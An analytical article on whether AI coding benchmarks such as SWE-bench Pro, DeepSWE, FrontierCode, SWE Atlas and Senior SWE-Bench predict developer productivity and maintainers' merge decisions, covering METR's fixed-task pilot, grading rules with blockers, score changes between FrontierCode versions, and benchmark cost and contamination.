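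The study convincingly supports a narrower point, that raw merge rates are a bad way to rank models. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, projects merged 91.7% of the pull requests naming Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant, so most of the apparent lead came from who was using each model and in which repositories.

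Hua thinks the results were probably flat because developers mostly hand over work that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand off no more than 20% of their work, and they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check. Pull request descriptions also gave no sign that people assigned harder work after an upgrade. This explanation fits the example of the developer whose old model already succeeds 95% of the time. It also gives reason to expect a different result if developers learn to trust newer models with harder tasks, though one week after a release may be too soon to see that change.

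### One task, two models

METR has since measured the speed that Hua's data could not. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dated 30 November, describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem and METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.)

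People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a speedup of

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Random assignment improves on Hua's upgrade comparison because participants' skill and enthusiasm for new tools didn't affect who got the better model. The task was also fixed, so participants couldn't save easy or difficult work for one model. The score is the running time of a program, so a better solution earns a better result even after the script works, whereas a pull request is either merged or not.

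This control limits the pilot to one task, and that task is favourable for AI. An agent can change the script, time it and try again, so it has a clear measure of whether each change helped. Most development work has no such measure. METR also counted active human time, so the speedup in clock time may differ if people spent long periods waiting for agents. Reaching the same result in 55% of the time also doesn't mean producing nearly twice as much. If most of the easy improvements come early, the two groups' scripts could run at similar speeds after eight hours.

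The models were also further apart. Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 53.4% for Opus 4.6, which is 26.6 points below Fable 5's. In Hua's suspension analysis, the lead was 10.8 points. A developer who always moves to the newest model would have gained the 26.6 points over several upgrades, and each gain may be too small to notice in a week of pull requests.

The results can both be true. Suppose work like METR's task takes up a share s of a developer's week, the better model makes that part 1.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Total output would then rise by a factor of

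1 / ((1 − s) + s / 1.8)

If s is one fifth, output rises by about 10%. This is just inside Hua's interval for weekly merged pull requests, even though the calculation assumes the larger gap between models and that developers spend all the saved time on more work. If s is one half, output rises by 29%, well outside the interval. Hua's data are therefore consistent with big gains on particular tasks, but make it unlikely that a typical upgrade quickly raises a developer's overall output by much more than 10%.

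Two other studies that Hua cites suggest better models help somewhat. Contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022. In an experiment with assigned consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in models cut the time people needed by about 8%. Neither study followed the same developers on coding work they had chosen themselves, and the Copilot upgrade came long before today's agents.

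For now, a company choosing between two recent models has little reason to expect a 10-point lead on SWE-bench Pro to mean 10% more finished work. The higher-scoring model might help a lot if the company's developers have many long tasks with a measurable goal, but hardly at all if they mainly use agents for small fixes.

### Why the measurements are getting harder

Nobody in METR's pilot has to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled its second trial but also means the pilot can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI. METR's other options also have drawbacks. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part. Short, intensive experiments with better pay could keep more people in the group without AI, but would show less about months of ordinary work.

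Larger samples are also hard to find. Hua estimates that detecting a 3-point change in the merge rate would take 650 to 1,500 developers who switched models, but the largest single upgrade in the study involved 458.

The models themselves have also become harder to test. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as those abilities improved. Companies therefore learn less from benchmarks about what the strongest models can do, and fewer developers are willing to show them how they would work without the models.

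## Can a benchmark measure whether code is fit to merge?

Developers' output is hard to measure, but a benchmark can try to judge code the way a maintainer would. Several benchmarks from 2026 still run the code, as SWE-bench does, but change where the tasks come from or what counts as success. Some also grade the agent's own tests, the size of its change and the quality of its code, and scores fall sharply when they do. The main reason to believe these scores predict real merges is still the care that went into building the benchmarks.

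### New tasks and tests of behaviour

DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 newly written tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at the company, says that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects. The writers never submit their solutions to those projects, which limits contamination. Most projects supply only one task, so a model can't raise its score much through familiarity with a single project, as it can with Django on SWE-bench Verified.

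The tests are also written by hand, and they check only what someone using the code could observe. A made-up example published with the talk involves a function called `runHook`, which has to run code that the user supplies. One test gives it code that finishes immediately and checks that the code ran. The other gives it code that waits ten milliseconds and checks that `runHook` waits too. The agent can choose how `runHook` works internally. In SWE-bench's pylint task, by contrast, the tests required a function name that did not appear in the issue.

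Testing both cases matters because agents often miss one. Datacurve examined attempts by Claude models and found that about two thirds left out part of a multi-part request.

DeepSWE's requests are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but they need more code. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines, more than five times its figure for Pro. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE runs the tests separately from the agent and deletes the parts of the project's history where an agent could look for an answer.

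Anyone can download the tasks, so outsiders can check them. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution against its own tests in under an hour for less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software, and four still failed after Kim installed it. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the environment, but SWE-bench's original pipeline would have removed any task whose reference patch failed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page also offers 36,289 results on individual tasks, so researchers can examine more than the average score.

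DeepSWE grades only behaviour, so an agent can copy code the project already has, or write no tests, and still get full marks. Shi adds that the benchmark has little refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and little searching for the cause of a bug. The top scores are already close together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models, and six score between 67.4% and 74.1%. With 113 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way.

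### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to grade what behavioural tests miss, and cites METR's maintainer study as one reason for building it. The first version came out in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and the project's rules for testing, formatting and style.

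The grader first runs hidden tests on the patched code, then runs the project's build and style commands, which must finish without an error.

Next, it runs the tests that the agent wrote on the old, unfixed code, where they have to fail. This is SWE-bench's fail-to-pass rule, applied to the agent's tests. The rule is fairly easy to meet, since a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it checks.

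Other criteria limit the scope of the patch. They can restrict which files the agent may change, cap the number of changed lines, or use a language model to check that a change stayed within one function. An agent that fixes a bug but also rewrites the surrounding code could fail these criteria.

Correct patches can use different names and wording, so FrontierCode has a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests or the program until they are compatible. In the pylint task, such a tool could replace the name in the tests with the name the agent chose. But the model may loosen a test too far, as Aggarwal and Hu's model sometimes did with SWE-bench tests. Mutagent's task is narrower and it may do better, but Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for it.

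Finally, a language model reads the patch and rates it against written instructions, for example on whether it follows the project's conventions. The patch meets the criterion if the rating is high enough.

The maintainers decide which criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would stop them from merging. The rest only affect the score. Each criterion has a weight w, and x is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Let b be 1 if the patch meets every blocker and 0 otherwise. Then

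score = b × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here is an example with invented criteria and weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass (blocker) | 40 | Met | Met |
| Agent's tests fail on the old code (blocker) | 20 | Met | Met |
| Only the necessary files change (blocker) | 15 | Met | Not met |
| Names follow the project's conventions | 15 | Not met | Met |
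| Code is easy to read | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 75% | 0% |

Patch B meets criteria worth 85 of the 100 points and still gets nothing, because it changed a file it should have left alone.

A model's overall score is therefore lower than the share of its patches that clear every blocker, unless all of those patches are perfect. If its passing patches averaged 80%, a score of 34.3% would mean that about 43% of its patches had passed (0.343 / 0.8). Cognition reports the pass rate separately.

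### A patch that works and still gets zero

Lu and colleagues publish one task in full, from a C++ program called jsonschema. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use the function for warnings throughout the program.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, like this (with the text shortened):

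```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the ordinary way to print to standard error, so both versions put the same text on the screen. But if the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the maintainer's version will send the whole warning there, while Claude's will send only the first line. A blocker rules out Claude's version, so it scores zero.

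A maintainer would have good reason to send this patch back, because the request was to put all warning logs behind one function and the patch leaves parts of them outside it. In the agent's defense, it had no chance to ask questions, and the request's description of where to use the function could be read as covering only the lines that begin with "warning:".

Giving this patch a zero is harder to justify than refusing to merge it. In a real review, the maintainer would leave a short comment and the agent could probably fix the problem in minutes, but FrontierCode gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. Its scores, like METR's acceptance rates, therefore describe only an agent's first draft.

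### From 34.3% to 54.6%, and back to 45.5%

Claude Opus 4.8 led in June, but its score depended heavily on which tasks counted. It got 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest, a set called Main, and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These figures imply that it averaged about 87% on the 50 easiest:

(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 86.8

Most later reports give the Main score. GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3% on version 1.1 by September, and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% by late October.

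The 20-point increase since June is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the change of version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution. This rule can only lower scores, so by itself it would make the real improvement larger than 20 points. Epoch AI still charts only version 1.1 results and lists version 2.0 separately, which is safer.

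Version 2.0, released on 27 October, is a different, harder test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and that the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the request describes a bug in one place and a similar piece of code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

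| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

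The models did not get worse between the two columns, so nobody should read 45.5% as a decline from 54.6%.

More blockers would lower the scores even if each one were no harder than before. As a rough guide, if the version 1.1 score is the chance P of meeting every blocker, and the blockers are independent, then adding 43% more of them lowers the chance to P^1.43. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is 0.546^1.43, or 42%, close to its actual 45.5%. For Kimi K3, it is 31%, far above its actual 17.7%. The extra blockers could therefore explain the whole drop for the best model, but the weaker models must also have had trouble with the larger tasks or the new kinds of criteria.

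The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Version 2.0 therefore separates the models more clearly, but that doesn't mean it ranks them by how mergeable their code is.

### How much do quality checks change the result?

FrontierCode's main score does not show whether a zero came from broken code or from a fault like the one in the warning-log task. Two other benchmarks make the difference easier to see.

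*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 tasks that Scale AI released in May. They cover three kinds of work that SWE-bench mostly leaves out: answering questions about how a codebase works (124 tasks), writing tests (90) and refactoring (70). Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a language model grades the answer against each item. To pass, an answer must meet every mandatory item.

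For refactoring, the grader also runs tests to check that the program still works. In one comparison, eight models using the same simple scaffold would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks if only the tests had counted. They passed between 10% and 39% when they also had to satisfy the checklist. Agents often left the refactoring incomplete, with old definitions or unused imports still in the code.

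The test-writing tasks have a stricter check than FrontierCode's. The grader first runs the agent's tests on working code, where they should pass. It then replaces the code being tested with a version that does nothing and reruns the tests, which should fail if they actually test that code.

The codebase questions can be graded as strictly as FrontierCode. One question is why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up the service, created two contacts with the same reply address and reproduced the fault. It failed the task because it never tried an address that matched no contact.

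Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent write behavioural tests to suit each solution, while a separate model judges the quality of the code. Its leaderboard then gives two figures. The "basic" rate counts runs that pass the tests, and the "tasteful" rate counts those that also pass every quality check:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
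| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |

The quality checks reverse the order of these three models. Their tasteful rates are only a few points apart, so the reversal may be partly chance, but the checks removed half of GLM-5.2's successes and two thirds of Gemini's. Publishing both figures also lets readers who distrust the judge use the test results instead.

### What does this kind of grading cost?

At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, or about three years for one person working full time. This much work keeps these benchmarks small, which limits how precisely they can compare models. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 54.6% could be almost 10 points either way, much larger than Claude Opus 5.5's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1.

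Some of that time went into testing the grading. Each author had to look for a bad solution that would pass and a good one that would fail, then write four solutions that deserved different scores. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task. The company also corrected many of the original fixes, and in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own change. One of its automated audits found a security hole in a project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

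Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't repeat these checks without its help. By contrast, Kim found four questionable tasks in DeepSWE for less than a dollar. A model may still have seen part of the answer to some FrontierCode tasks in training, because the maintainers built many of them from changes their projects had already made in public.

The private tasks also make Cognition's main accuracy claim hard to assess. Lu and colleagues describe their 81% figure in one place as the reduction in wrong patches accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all grading errors, compared with "other leading benchmarks". The second measure would also include correct patches rejected, so a benchmark could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

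Using a model as a judge adds another source of error, because the model can misapply even a good criterion written by maintainers, as earlier studies of such judges found. FrontierCode limits this risk by using ordinary tests wherever it can.

The companies that make these benchmarks have commercial interests too. Datacurve builds training data and uses DeepSWE partly to test whether that data improves models. Cognition advertised its own coding model, SWE-2, as scoring within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% lower cost. In the same announcement, Cognition reported Terminal-Bench 4 scores of 27.3% for SWE-2 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

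That contrast doesn't show that FrontierCode favours Cognition's model. SWE-2 also beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, which another company made, and Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 even though SWE-2 came sixth of the eight models compared. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. That lead should have shrunk on the new tasks if Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the quirks of version 1.1.

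### Do the scores predict real merges?

FrontierCode checks more of what reviewers care about than SWE-bench, and people who review code for these projects wrote its criteria, so it probably predicts their decisions somewhat better. Lu and colleagues support their claim to measure mergeability with their method and their estimate of grading errors, but they don't report how often maintainers would accept the patches that pass. Berndt and colleagues wrote in October that researchers still need to test whether checklist scores like these reflect code quality.

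METR's study of SWE-bench Verified shows how someone could test this. Maintainers who had not written FrontierCode's criteria would review passing and failing patches without knowing their grades. If they accepted the passing patches almost as often as human-written ones, that would be strong evidence for the benchmark's design.

Maintainers also disagree, so one maintainer's blockers may rule out patches that another would accept. A study with two or more reviewers per project could measure how much a FrontierCode score depends on who wrote the criteria.

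Testing whether the scores predict developers' output would be harder. Another researcher could repeat Hua's comparison of model upgrades using FrontierCode scores instead of SWE-bench Pro scores. But the developers in that comparison already got nearly all of their pull requests merged, so even a perfect measure of mergeability would have had little variation to predict. The number of changes reviewers request, or the number of fixes needed after a merge, would be a better outcome to test the scores against.
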